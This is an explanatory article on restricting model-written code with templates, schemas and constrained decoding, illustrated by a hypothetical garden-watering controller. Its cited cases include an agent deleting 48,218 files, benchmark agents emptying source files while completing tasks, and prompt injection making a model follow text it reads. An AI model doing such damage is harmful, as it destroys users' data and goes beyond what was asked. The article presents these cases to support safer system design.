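# Constraining language-model code generation with fixed templates, and the limits of this approach

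## What can go wrong when a language model writes commands

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers increasingly use language models to operate other software. A person types a request in ordinary language, the model writes code, and a computer runs it. The code might look up an order, move a file or open a water valve. Because the model can in principle write anything, developers often restrict it, commonly with a template, which is code fixed in advance. Some templates are program skeletons in which the model may only fill a few marked gaps (slots), and others are closed lists of commands from which it must choose. Templates rule out certain failures completely but do nothing about others. Telling these failures apart requires knowing how a model produces code and what it means for code to be right.

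### From request to action

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a character, a word or a fragment of a word, and each model has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. At each step, the model takes the request and the text so far and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

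Suppose the text so far reads `open_valve(2, ` and the user asked for ten minutes. A model might assign a probability of 95% to `10` and 2% to `ten`, and spread the remaining 3% over the rest of the vocabulary. Most draws then give a usable command, but about one in fifty gives a word where the valve controller expects a number. Training reduces the share of bad draws, often greatly. Still, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that sampling does not formally guarantee that the result obeys the rules of a programming language.

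According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, and other software, usually the developer's own application, carries it out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its own models, divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, which are functions the model can request. The model returns a tool call, which gives the name of a function and values for its inputs. The application runs the function with those values and sends the result back, and the model then either replies to the user or makes another call. A tool can be as narrow as a weather lookup or as broad as a shell, the text interface through which a user can give a computer almost any instruction.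 Anthropic publishes a standard shell tool.

A developer can block unwanted tokens before the next one is drawn (constrained decoding), check the finished code before it runs (an output filter), or run it in an isolated environment that limits what it can reach (a sandbox). A person can also read the code first. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) deals with settings where nobody does, such as robots and video games that generate new rules during play, so the code has to be right the first time. An automatic garden is a simpler example, since no programmer looks at the command before the water flows.

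### A garden with one command

A hypothetical watering system has four zones. Zone 2 holds tomatoes, zone 3 holds young lettuces, and zones 1 and 4 are beds along the wall. The system has a single command, `open_valve(zone, minutes)`, which opens a zone's valve, waits the given number of minutes, and closes it. The zone must be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the time must be a whole number of minutes from 1 to 30. That makes 4 × 30 = 120 possible commands, few enough for a developer to review one by one.

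The tool format in OpenAI's guide suits this garden well. The developer writes the function's name and a schema, which describes the fields a tool call must have and the type of value each may take. The schema can also list the permitted values. OpenAI advises developers to use such lists to "make invalid states unrepresentable". It gives the counterexample of `toggle_light(on, off)`, whose two yes-or-no inputs allow a call that switches the light on and off at the same time.

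A model that writes unrestricted Python, a general-purpose programming language, can do more with the same garden. In the prompts from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), a model that acts through Python may put loops and conditions around its tool calls, while a model that acts through JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, may make only one tool call at a time. "Water every bed for ten minutes unless it rained last night" takes a handful of lines in Python. With `open_valve` alone, watering the beds takes four separate calls, and the model cannot check for rain because no command reads a rain gauge.

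The drawback is that a Python program can do whatever the computer account running it can do. A program meant to water the tomatoes could also rewrite the watering schedule, delete the household's photographs or send its passwords to a stranger. Hugging Face, which publishes a library for running model-written Python, warns in the *smolagents documentation* that running such code in one's own environment is "inherently risky". The causes it lists include plain error by the model, which it rates as a low risk, and prompt injection, in which the model reads text, on a web page for instance, and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reported incidents and exploits in which AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) damaged or exposed files. Deletion was involved in 39% of them. In 42%, the harm fell outside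 the project the agent was working on, affecting system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. These are shares of reported cases and don't measure how often such harm occurs.

### Five standards for code

People can mean several things when they call code "correct", and at least five of them need to be distinguished for the garden.

Code is *well-formed* if it obeys the grammar, the set of rules that defines which strings are allowed as output. The command `open_valve(2, 10` is not well-formed because the closing bracket is missing.

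Code is *well-typed* if it uses only declared names, with values of the kinds that the language's rules require. `open_valve("tomatoes", 10)` is grammatical but not well-typed, because it supplies a word where the function needs a number. Language models make type errors more often than grammar errors. Mündler and colleagues had open-weight models from before 2025 write TypeScript, a language that checks types before a program runs. On average, 94% of the errors that stopped the code from compiling were type errors, and 6% were grammar errors.

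Code is *executable* if it runs to the end without an error in the system it was written for. `open_valve(7, 10)` correctly passes two whole numbers, but it stops with an error because the controller has no valve for zone 7. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 failed programs written by seven models, most of them small or fairly old. Of these programs, 52,669 failed in the compiler, which translates and checks a program before it runs, and 34,057 crashed while running on at least one test. Causes of the crashes included division by zero, a position beyond the end of a list, and a value of the right type but outside the range an operation accepts, such as the 7 in `open_valve(7, 10)`.

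The boundaries between these standards depend partly on the developer. If the grammar itself lists the zones 1 to 4, then `open_valve(7, 10)` is no longer a well-formed command that crashes. It is simply ill-formed, and software can reject it before anything happens. They also depend on the language. Nogueira and colleagues note that an undeclared variable stops a compiled program before it starts, whereas in an interpreted language such as Python it may come to light only while the program runs. In a garden the difference matters. Suppose the free-Python system can switch valves directly, and the model writes:

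```python
valve.open(2)
time.sleep(60 * minutes)
valve.close(2)
```

A program that crashes can still cause harm. If nothing earlier in the program gives `minutes` a value, Python opens the valve, then stops with an error on the next line, before the instruction to close it. The water runs until somebody notices.

Code is *harmless* if running it damages nothing that the people it affects would want to keep. A Python loop that calls `open_valve(3, 30)` forty-eight times in a row is not harmless. Each call is one of the 120 permitted commands and runs without error, but together they water the lettuces for twenty-four hours.

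Code is *intended* if it does what the person who made the request meant. When somebody asks for water on the tomatoes and the model writes `open_valve(1, 10)`, the command runs but waters the wrong bed. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs compile and look sensible, and only the user can say which one is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) expresses the same idea in terms of sets, where a program is correct exactly when it belongs to the set of programs the user intends. No computer can check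 this directly, because its only evidence of what the user intends is a request in ordinary language, which has no formal meaning.

Checking each of these standards requires different information. Software can check whether a command is well-formed from the text and the grammar, and whether it is well-typed if it also has the list of declared names and their types. Whether the command will run also depends on the machinery, such as whether the controller is switched on. Whether it will cause harm depends on the soil, the weather and what else is in the garden, and whether it is the intended command depends on what somebody had in mind. Nogueira and colleagues left programs with wrong output out of their study largely for this reason, since a crash produces an error message, but recognizing a wrong answer requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

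Code can run without errors and still do harm that nobody intended. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it rests on one person's word. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment and came across junctions, which look like folders on a Windows computer but point to files kept elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the developer's live work. On this account, the deletions ran without errors.

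*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It studies "harmful success", in which an agent completes a benign task but does damage along the way. In its example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run several times without adding the same text twice. The agent merges the files correctly but then empties the source file so that a second run finds nothing to add. Across 150 such tasks, four strong agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed the task 95.1% of the time on average, but only 37.0% of the time without causing the harm in question.

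Those figures don't show how agents behave in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues deliberately reworded ordinary tasks until an agent both succeeded and did damage, then kept the best examples. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 and accepted 84% as valid, so some of the harms are open to dispute. But the tested agents weren't used to build the benchmark, and they still did damage on most of the tasks. They would have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only whether they completed the task.

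In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. Malformed commands or tool calls played a part in 2.87% of the episodes and faulty code in 17.82%. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% and had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% (an episode can carry more than one label). The method probably undercounts simpler failures, such as malformed commands, because developers have no reason to complain when an agent gets an error message and fixes its own command. Even with a generous allowance for that, developers complain mostly about code that does the wrong thing, and much less often about malformed commands.

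### Four requests

Four requests to the garden system help show which of the five standards a template can guarantee, and under what conditions.

The request "Water the tomatoes in zone 2 for ten minutes" is clear, and only one of the 120 possible commands, `open_valve(2, 10)`, does what the person meant.

"Give the beds by the wall a good soak" is ambiguous because it has at least two plausible readings that call for code with different behaviour. The plural suggests both of the beds by the wall, which would take two commands, but a person who thinks of zone 4 as "the beds by the wall" and zone 1 as "the herbs" means only zone 4. The length of a good soak is also unclear, since twenty minutes and thirty are both defensible.

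The request "Water the tomatoes for minus blue minutes" is nonsensical, meaning that no available action satisfies it under any reading. A colour is not a length of time, and a valve cannot stay open for a negative number of minutes. The person may have mistyped, be testing the system, or be a young child. A human gardener would ask what they meant. A system that can output only the 120 commands cannot output a question, and all of those commands open a valve.

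The request "Flood zone 3" is harmful but easy to understand. The single command closest to what the person wants is `open_valve(3, 30)`, which is well-formed, well-typed and executable. Whether it drowns the lettuces depends on the drainage and on how many times the system will accept the same request.

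## Templates, from code skeletons to closed lists of actions

The garden's `open_valve(zone, minutes)` command is one of several templates its developer could have written. Programmers generated code from templates long before they had language models. *Hybrid Code Generation* (Busch, 2026), a dissertation on combining the two, describes a conventional template as text with static parts, which never change, and dynamic parts, which depend on the input. When a language model supplies the input, it matters how much of the code is static and whether anything stops the model from changing the static parts.

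### Four kinds of template

The loosest kind is a skeleton, which is unfinished code that the developer puts in the prompt (the text the model receives) with a request to complete it:

```python
def water_garden():
    # TODO: work out the zone and the number of minutes
    open_valve(zone, minutes)
```

A good model usually follows the prompt's instruction to fill the gap in the skeleton and leave the rest unchanged. But it is still writing ordinary Python, so it can fill the gap with anything from `zone = 2` to an instruction that deletes files, and it can also rewrite the surrounding lines. The skeleton makes some programs more likely than others but doesn't rule any out.

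A small restricted language is stricter, because it has no words for anything outside its purpose. Programmers call a language that covers a single field a domain-specific language. Suppose the garden gains a rain gauge. The developer could then define a language with only two kinds of line:

```
water ZONE for MINUTES
unless rain: water ZONE for MINUTES
```

"Water every bed for ten minutes unless it rained last night" now takes four lines. The model chooses the number of lines, their order, their values, and which ones depend on the rain. It can't access the household's photographs, because nothing in the language refers to files. It can still write forty-eight lines that overwater the lettuces, unless the developer also limits program length.

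Stricter again is fixed code with slots. The model supplies only values, and a separate program checks them and renders the code, which means it puts the values into lines that the model never writes. For the tomatoes the model returns `{"zone": 2, "minutes": 10}`. The program confirms that both values are permitted, and renders:

```python
valve.open(2)
time.sleep(60 * 10)
valve.close(2)
```

In the free-Python version, a missing value for `minutes` left the water running. That can't happen here, because the program renders nothing until it has both values. The model chooses only the zone and the time.

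The strictest template is a closed list of complete commands, from which the model picks one entry:

```
A  open_valve(1, 15)
B  open_valve(2, 10)
C  open_valve(3, 5)
D  open_valve(4, 15)
```

A list of all 120 commands would permit exactly what the slots permit, but the developer can also leave out particular combinations. No entry above gives the lettuces in zone 3 more than five minutes, whereas slots checked one at a time allow every zone with every duration. However, lists grow quickly. OpenAI's feature for enforcing a schema allows at most 1,000 listed values per schema, according to the company's guide, *Structured Outputs*. The garden's 120 commands fit within that limit, but if each command also named one of 24 starting hours, there would be 2,880.

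### Asking and enforcing

A developer can describe any of these templates in a prompt, for example by asking for a letter from A to D, but the model may not follow it. Enforcing a template means using software to keep output that doesn't fit the template from running. The software can restrict what the model writes as it writes, through constrained decoding, or check the output afterwards and reject what doesn't fit.

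How reliably a model follows a format requested in the prompt depends heavily on the model. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) described schemas in prompts to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, asked for JSON only, and checked the output of 3,997 attempts. On the main schemas, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the check in 3.5% of attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 66.1%. Most commonly, the model wrapped its JSON in the marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the checker couldn't read it. Removing the marks allowed only 48% of those outputs to pass, because the others broke another rule, usually a limit on length. In a few cases, the schema had no obvious place for the right answer. For example, identifiers had to begin with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue` for something named after a street address.

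Verma's software did enforce the schemas after the fact. It rejected each invalid output, sent the model the error message and allowed up to three more tries. Of 973 runs, each requiring three outputs, 948 finished. Checking afterwards therefore keeps invalid output from getting through, but it adds delay and sometimes leaves the user with nothing. Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, where three would have been enough. This was partly because of the error messages. When an output was unreadable as JSON and also broke a length limit, the message reported only the JSON error, so the model could get the length error only in a later round. All 24 of Haiku's unfinished runs ended on a length limit.

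Small models can fail completely to produce a required format when a developer only asks for it. *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of software that reads auction catalogues, found that compressed models running on local hardware produced no valid JSON until the software enforced it. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six open-weight models on reasoning problems in four output formats. Enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but it did not raise the share of correct answers, which went from 57.3% to 55.7% when counted regardless of format.

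Asking a model to use only certain functions can also make it less accurate. Hajali (2023), in *Function Constrained Program Synthesis*, told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems with 21 supplied functions, which copied common Python functions under new names, and to avoid the originals. Both models used the new functions on most problems, but they still called forbidden ones at more than half the rate of models without that instruction. GPT-4's success rate fell from 85.4% to 73.9%, although the supplied functions did the same work as those they replaced. Both models are long out of date, but the result shows that a restriction can make a task harder for a model even when it removes nothing the task needs. A developer who only asks for the restriction risks this loss of accuracy without any guarantee that the model will comply.

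When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024, it reported that in its own tests a new model followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with under 40% for an older model. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* attributes the improvement to both enforcement and extra training on such schemas, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of enforcement alone. According to OpenAI's current guide, the output may still not match the schema in two cases, when the model refuses a request on safety grounds and when the output reaches its maximum length before it is complete.

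### A skeleton for windscreen wipers

*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a skeleton helps a language model write car software. The task was to write a Python program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the hood is open. The program reads and controls the car through the Vehicle Signal Specification, a standard catalogue of names for a vehicle's parts and readings. It needs two of these names, `Vehicle.Body.Hood.IsOpen` and `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`.

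Each model received three versions of the prompt. The first described the task in a single sentence. The second added a list of all the signals for the hood and front wipers, about twenty in total. The third added a code skeleton with the imports, the outline of the application and the code that starts it. The skeleton had two gaps marked TODO, one for setting up the application and one for what it does once running.

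Pavel and colleagues scored each program out of 1.0, taking off 0.2 for compilation or runtime errors and 0.1 for a wrong or mishandled signal. They then sent the error messages back and asked for a repair. The table gives the first and last score in each series.

| Model | One sentence | With signal list | With list and skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.0, after two repairs |
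| GPT-4.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 1.0, after one repair |
| Codex | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 0.9, never solved |

Seven smaller models that ran offline (StarCoder 1B, TinyLlama, three versions of CodeLlama 7B, Phi-2 and DeepSeek-Coder) produced no sensible code even with the skeleton. Newer models have superseded all ten, and a single task is weak evidence of general success rates.

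The errors are more informative than the scores. Given only a sentence, the three larger models invented signals that don't exist. The list stopped this, but they then chose `Wiping.System.Mode` over `Wiping.Mode`, both of which were on the list. The skeleton removed mistakes in imports and start-up code because those lines were already written. The remaining errors were the wrong signal, an attempt to set a signal that a program can't set, and a number where the car expected text. Slots with declared types could have caught the last two, but no check against the list could have caught the first. Codex's final attempts left the wipers running with the hood open, and it declared the task impossible with the signals it had been given.

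The models in this experiment could still change the skeleton. *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* (Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues, 2025), from the same Munich group, adds a check before the model writes anything. Software retrieves the relevant signals from the catalogue and validates them, and the model then works from those. In early results on emergency braking, the generated code used valid signals. This check addresses signals that don't exist, but the code could still use the wrong signal from the catalogue.

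### The argument for valid actions

The case for strict templates is an argument that whatever the model outputs, only valid actions can run. It has four premises:

1. The fixed part of the template is correct.
2. Every slot is closed, so that it accepts only combinations of values the developer has approved.
3. Rendering cannot change the structure of the code.
4. Nothing except rendered code reaches the executor, the software that runs it.

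If all four premises hold, the only code that runs is code the developer wrote correctly, with approved values in the places meant for them. The worst the model can do is choose a valid command that nobody wanted. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on how capable or well trained the model is. But it needs all four premises, and each can fail even in a garden this simple.

The fixed part shown earlier, with its three lines for opening the valve, waiting and closing it, is faulty. If the controller restarts during the ten-minute wait, the program never reaches its last line and the valve stays open. All 120 commands share this fault. Busch describes the same problem with a generator of web applications, where security tools found flaws in the generated programs and the team had to trace them back to the templates. But one correction to a template fixes every program generated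 from it afterwards.

A developer can easily leave a slot open, for example by adding one for a free-text note in the household's log, and can then no longer review every possible output. Even when each slot accepts only permitted values, some combinations can do damage. If the old pipe to zone 4 can take only ten minutes of pressure, `open_valve(4, 30)` bursts it, although 4 is a permitted zone and 30 a permitted time. Verma points out that JSON Schema, the standard notation for such descriptions, has no way to express checks for agreement between fields, so an application has to make them once the output is complete. In a small garden, the developer can avoid the problem by going back to a list of whole commands.

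Rendering can break code even when every slot is closed. Say the developer replaces zone numbers with names, and one of the approved names is "Gran's herbs". The template puts the name between single quotation marks:

```python
log('Watering Gran's herbs')
```

Python reads the apostrophe as the end of the text and rejects the program, so the output isn't well-formed even though the developer approved the value. In an open slot, an attacker can use the same gap to add commands. This happens because the template treats code as a string of characters. Busch's tool instead parses a working example program into a tree that represents its structure, and the developer attaches the slots to branches of the tree. The tool can then determine what kind of code belongs in each slot and generate checks that a value fits there.

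Input other than a completed template can also reach the executor. Suppose the model is cut off while writing the number 30, and its output ends at `{"zone": 3, "minutes": 3`. A strict program rejects this, but one that supplies the missing bracket waters the lettuces for three minutes, a permitted time, instead of 30. The problem is much bigger if the garden assistant also has a shell, perhaps to look up the weather forecast, because it may then be able to bypass the template and send instructions straight to the valve controller.

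### Names inside the template

The names in a template, such as `zone` and `minutes`, also influence the model, even when software enforces everything around them. In JSON, a field's name comes before its value, so the name is already in the model's context when it generates the value.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. Constrained decoding made seven open-weight models answer in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Two conditions used the same format except for the name of the reasoning field, which was `steps` in one and a whole instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning in the other. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.27% to 89.08% and lowered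 Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.50% to 48.45%. Five of the seven models improved and two got worse, all by more than chance would readily explain.

The drop for Llama-3.2-3B may have come less from the wording than from a mismatch between the prompt, which still described a field called `steps`, and the decoder, which forced the model to write the long name. When Le used the long name in both places, the same model reached 68.46%, its best result. The evidence is weaker on Math500, a harder set of problems, where only two of the seven effects were clearly different from zero, and both were negative. Results could also depend on how the software picked tokens. For a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the long name raised the GSM8K score by 6.44 points when the software always took the most likely token, but lowered it by 13.44 points when the software sampled with some randomness.

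Le also derives a condition under which a better name is sure to remain better once a format is enforced. Let *G* be the improvement in expected score that the new name would bring if the model wrote the field's value freely. Enforcement can shift the expected score under either name by at most √(*D*/2), where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far enforcement moves the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. If *D*₀ belongs to the old name and *D*₁ to the new one, the improvement survives whenever

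*G* > √(*D*₀/2) + √(*D*₁/2).

A helpful name is therefore safest when the model would mostly have followed the format without it. Le didn't measure these quantities, so we can't use the condition to predict which models a given name will help.

These were small models solving mathematics problems with a two-field format, and larger models operating tools may react less. But the mechanism is general, and OpenAI advises developers to give fields clear and intuitive names. Suppose the second field in the garden example were called `duration`. Somebody asks for thirty seconds of water on the seedlings, and the model writes 30. The value is within bounds, so the template renders it and the water runs for half an hour. Naming the field `minutes` makes that mistake less likely, though no check would catch it under either name.

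### What developers give up

Conventional templates work only for the cases their developers foresaw. *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a template that generates Java code for a company's employees. The template correctly produces the routine code for reading and changing an employee's details. For a method that calculates a long-service bonus, however, it can produce only a stub that stops with an error, because it contains no rules for calculating bonuses.

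In their system, iEcoreGen, a conventional generator first turns a diagram of the program's parts into Java files with unfinished methods. A language model then completes those methods, and a merging step copies only the completed methods and any new imports and helper methods back into the original files. Unlike the wiper skeleton, this one is enforced, because the merging step discards any other changes the model makes. But the model can still write any Java code inside each method body.

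He and colleagues compared iEcoreGen with the same models given the requirements and the diagram but no template, and allowed to fix compilation errors. Across twenty tasks and five models, the share of programs that passed all their tests was between 3 and 17 percentage points higher with iEcoreGen. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, went from 58% to 75%. The template alone doesn't explain the gain, because iEcoreGen also has the model turn the requirements into a detailed specification for each method before it writes any code. Without that step, DeepSeek's score fell to 32%, well below the 58% it reached with no template.

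The programs compiled about as often with iEcoreGen as without it, though slightly less often for the two weakest models, which had trouble with the naming conventions of the generated code. He and colleagues found 145 distinct errors in a sample of 200 programs from the two best models. Only five were compilation errors, while in 62 cases the program left out something required.

Busch restricts the model further. In the dissertation's example, a designer draws the screens of a simple browser game and the permitted moves between them, and a conventional generator turns the drawing into working code. The designer then explains the rules of the game in ordinary language. The language model returns only values for a template, such as the buttons to show on each screen and where they lead, and the conventionally generated code checks whether a move is allowed. The model can change only what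 the developer marked as changeable, so the rest is certain to appear in the finished game. Busch uses this guarantee to include labels in the code that let testing software explore the game automatically and map its behaviour, so the designer can see whether it matches what they meant.

The drawback is that a developer has to anticipate everything the model may vary. Busch's templates allow four operations on a marked piece of code: delete it, repeat it, include it under a condition, or replace it with any text. Only replacement gives the model the full freedom of ordinary code generation, and Busch advises caution with it where certainty about the output matters. Giving the model more freedom in a slot therefore weakens the guarantees about what it produces there. A request to water the tomatoes until the soil is damp can't be carried out until a developer adds a command that reads a moisture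 sensor, even if the model interprets the request correctly.

Limits that are slightly too tight also cause failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 15.7% of Verma's checks, mostly by running a little over a length limit. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, the failure rate dropped to 5.6%. Whether the original limits were worth keeping depends on what the rest of the application could accept, so the developer has to find that out before finalizing the template.

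## Enforcing a grammar while the model writes

Constrained decoding blocks each token that would break the grammar before the model adds it to the text. The output therefore obeys the grammar, even if the model is small or predicts poorly. But blocking tokens also changes which of the permitted commands the model writes.

### The check on each token

A grammar for the garden needs only three rules, in which the vertical bar means "or":

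```
COMMAND  →  open_valve(ZONE, MINUTES)
ZONE     →  1 | 2 | 3 | 4
MINUTES  →  1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 30
```

These rules define the same 120 commands as before. While the model writes, the software keeps track of the endings that would still turn the text into one of them. At the start there are 120 endings, each a whole command. After `open_valve(2, ` there are thirty, from `1)` to `30)`, and after `open_valve(2, 3` there are two, `)` and `0)`. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this set, the derivative. For a language *L* (a set of allowed strings) and a text *c*, the derivative contains every string *w* for which *c* followed by *w* belongs to *L*. If the derivative is empty, no ending can turn the text into an allowed string.

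Each step of constrained decoding then goes as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software checks, for each token, whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into an allowed string.
3. It sets the probability of every token that fails the check to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
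5. It draws a token from what remains and adds it to the text.

The end token passes the check only when the text is a complete command, and drawing it stops the process. In the earlier example, the model gave `ten` a 2% probability after `open_valve(2, `. Step 3 removes `ten` because no allowed command begins with `open_valve(2, ten`.

The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text can be extended to an allowed string, every step preserves that property, and generation ends only on a complete string. This doesn't prove that generation ever ends, which matters for grammars that allow endless output. Mündler and colleagues use a version of the loop that needs less computation. It draws a token, checks only that token, and draws again if the check fails. The probabilities are the same, and the extra draws don't require running the model again.

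A parser checks code against a grammar, but an ordinary parser judges only complete programs. It rejects both `open_valve(2, 1` and `open_valve(2, ten`, although the first needs only a closing bracket and nothing added to the second could make it valid. Type checkers have the same limitation. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `1 + myString`, which seems to add a number to text but may be about to become `1 + myString.length`, a sum of two numbers. The checker must also handle words that may be unfinished. The `3` in `open_valve(2, 3` could be the complete number 3 or the first digit of 30, and the checker must allow for both until the next character shows which it is.

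### Automata and tokens

Listing every remaining ending is feasible for 120 commands but not for a programming language, so real tools use automata. A finite automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The software begins in a start state and follows the matching arrow for each character it reads. To check the number of minutes, it needs only four states:

| What the software has read | Characters it allows next |
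|---|---|
| Nothing yet | `1` to `9` |
| `1` or `2` | `0` to `9`, or `)` |
| `3` | `0` or `)` |
| `4` to `9`, or any two-digit number | `)` |

Finite automata can check exactly the patterns that programmers write as regular expressions, such as `[1-9]|[12][0-9]|30` for the minutes. They can't check brackets nested to any depth. If the garden language allowed conditions such as `unless (rain or (wind and frost))`, the software would have to track how many brackets were open, and a machine with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed limit. A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a pile of symbols that can be added or removed only at the top. The automaton adds a symbol for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and allows the program to end only when none of these symbols is left.

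Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, point out that JSON in general needs a stack, because objects can be nested to any depth. JSON that follows a particular schema usually doesn't, since the schema limits the nesting. Most tool calls therefore need only an automaton without a stack.

Another difficulty is that the tokens a model writes rarely line up with the characters or whole symbols a grammar uses. In the call `foo(x="bar")`, a parser treats `x`, `=` and `"bar"` as separate symbols. A model may write `x="` as a single token, which combines a name, an operator and an opening quotation mark, and then split `bar` into `ba` and `r`. A model can also produce the same text from different tokens, writing `10` as one token or as `1` and then `0`. Forcing the model to follow the grammar's boundaries would avoid the mismatch but can make its output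 worse.

Koo and colleagues solve the problem with a transducer, a second machine that reads tokens and outputs their characters. Combining it with the grammar's automaton gives a new automaton that reads tokens directly. In the garden example, the token `10)` would take this automaton from the start of the number to the end of the command in one move. On a set of science questions with a required output format, the small model Gemma-2B followed the format in 9% of its responses without the constraint, and Gemma-7B did so in 65%. With the constraint, both models followed the format every time.

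Speed was an obstacle for a long time because a simple implementation runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,000. For a finite automaton, the software can work out the allowed tokens for each state in advance. For a pushdown automaton, the allowed tokens also depend on the stack, which can grow without limit. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite automaton can recognize all the stacks on which a given token is allowed. Its method merges these automata for the whole vocabulary into one, which reads the stack once per step and returns all the allowed tokens. On the grammars of programming languages, this is up to 700 times faster than earlier tools, and the model writes almost as fast as it would without a constraint. Preparing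 a complex grammar can take a long time, but developers can share the result.

Some tools run faster by approximating the check. Li, Dong and colleagues report that the widely used tool SynCode checks only the first two grammar symbols in each token and so lets some invalid tokens through. Well-formed output is guaranteed only if the check is exact, so developers who rely on that guarantee need to know whether their tool checks exactly.

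### What commercial services enforce

Constrained decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that outsiders therefore couldn't apply the method to models behind services such as OpenAI's. The companies now run it themselves, as OpenAI does through Structured Outputs. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal arrives in a separate field outside the schema.

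Anthropic offers the same kind of enforcement for tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, when a developer sets `strict` to true for a tool, the service restricts the model's sampling to valid tokens, so the inputs match the tool's schema. The feature entered public beta in November 2025 and became generally available in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025).

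A service that offers "structured" output may not enforce the schema. Groq, which runs other companies' models on its own chips, leaves strict mode off by default, so the output may not match. Strict mode wasn't the default at OpenAI either, and Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on the reasons. Sanders said that the first request with a new schema is slow, because the service has to convert the schema into a grammar, and that the service supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. He added that strict mode makes failures rarer but more catastrophic, since a model that goes wrong can get stuck printing valid output in a loop.

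Most services enforce only JSON. Among the commercial models in *The Format Tax*, only OpenAI's could be constrained by a grammar for another format. A developer who wants to enforce the garden language, with lines such as `water 2 for 10`, may therefore have to choose a model whose service supports custom grammars or run an open-weight model with separate software.

### How a question becomes a command

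Suppose the garden gains a second command, `close_valve(zone)`, which stops the water early. Somebody asks for "a good soak" for the beds by the wall, and the model is inclined to ask which beds they mean. Its first token might have these probabilities:

| First token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| `I`, the start of a question to the user | 0.70 | 0 |
| `open` | 0.10 | 0.67 |
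| `close` | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| All other tokens | 0.15 | 0 |

The grammar allows only `open` and `close`, which together had a probability of 0.15. Dividing each word's probability by 0.15 gives 0.67 and 0.33. Without the grammar, the model would probably have asked a question, but now it opens a valve about two-thirds of the time and closes one the rest of the time. The finished command looks the same as one to which the model had assigned a high probability.

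Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the share of probability on allowed tokens the *feasible mass*, written α. Blocking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by 1/α, here by 6.67. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old, which is the average logarithm of that factor, is therefore

log(1/α).

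With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 1.9 for α = 0.15. If the model was certain to write an allowed token anyway, α is 1 and the divergence is zero. Reddy and colleagues call the total divergence over all steps, averaged over the constrained model's outputs, the "projection tax".

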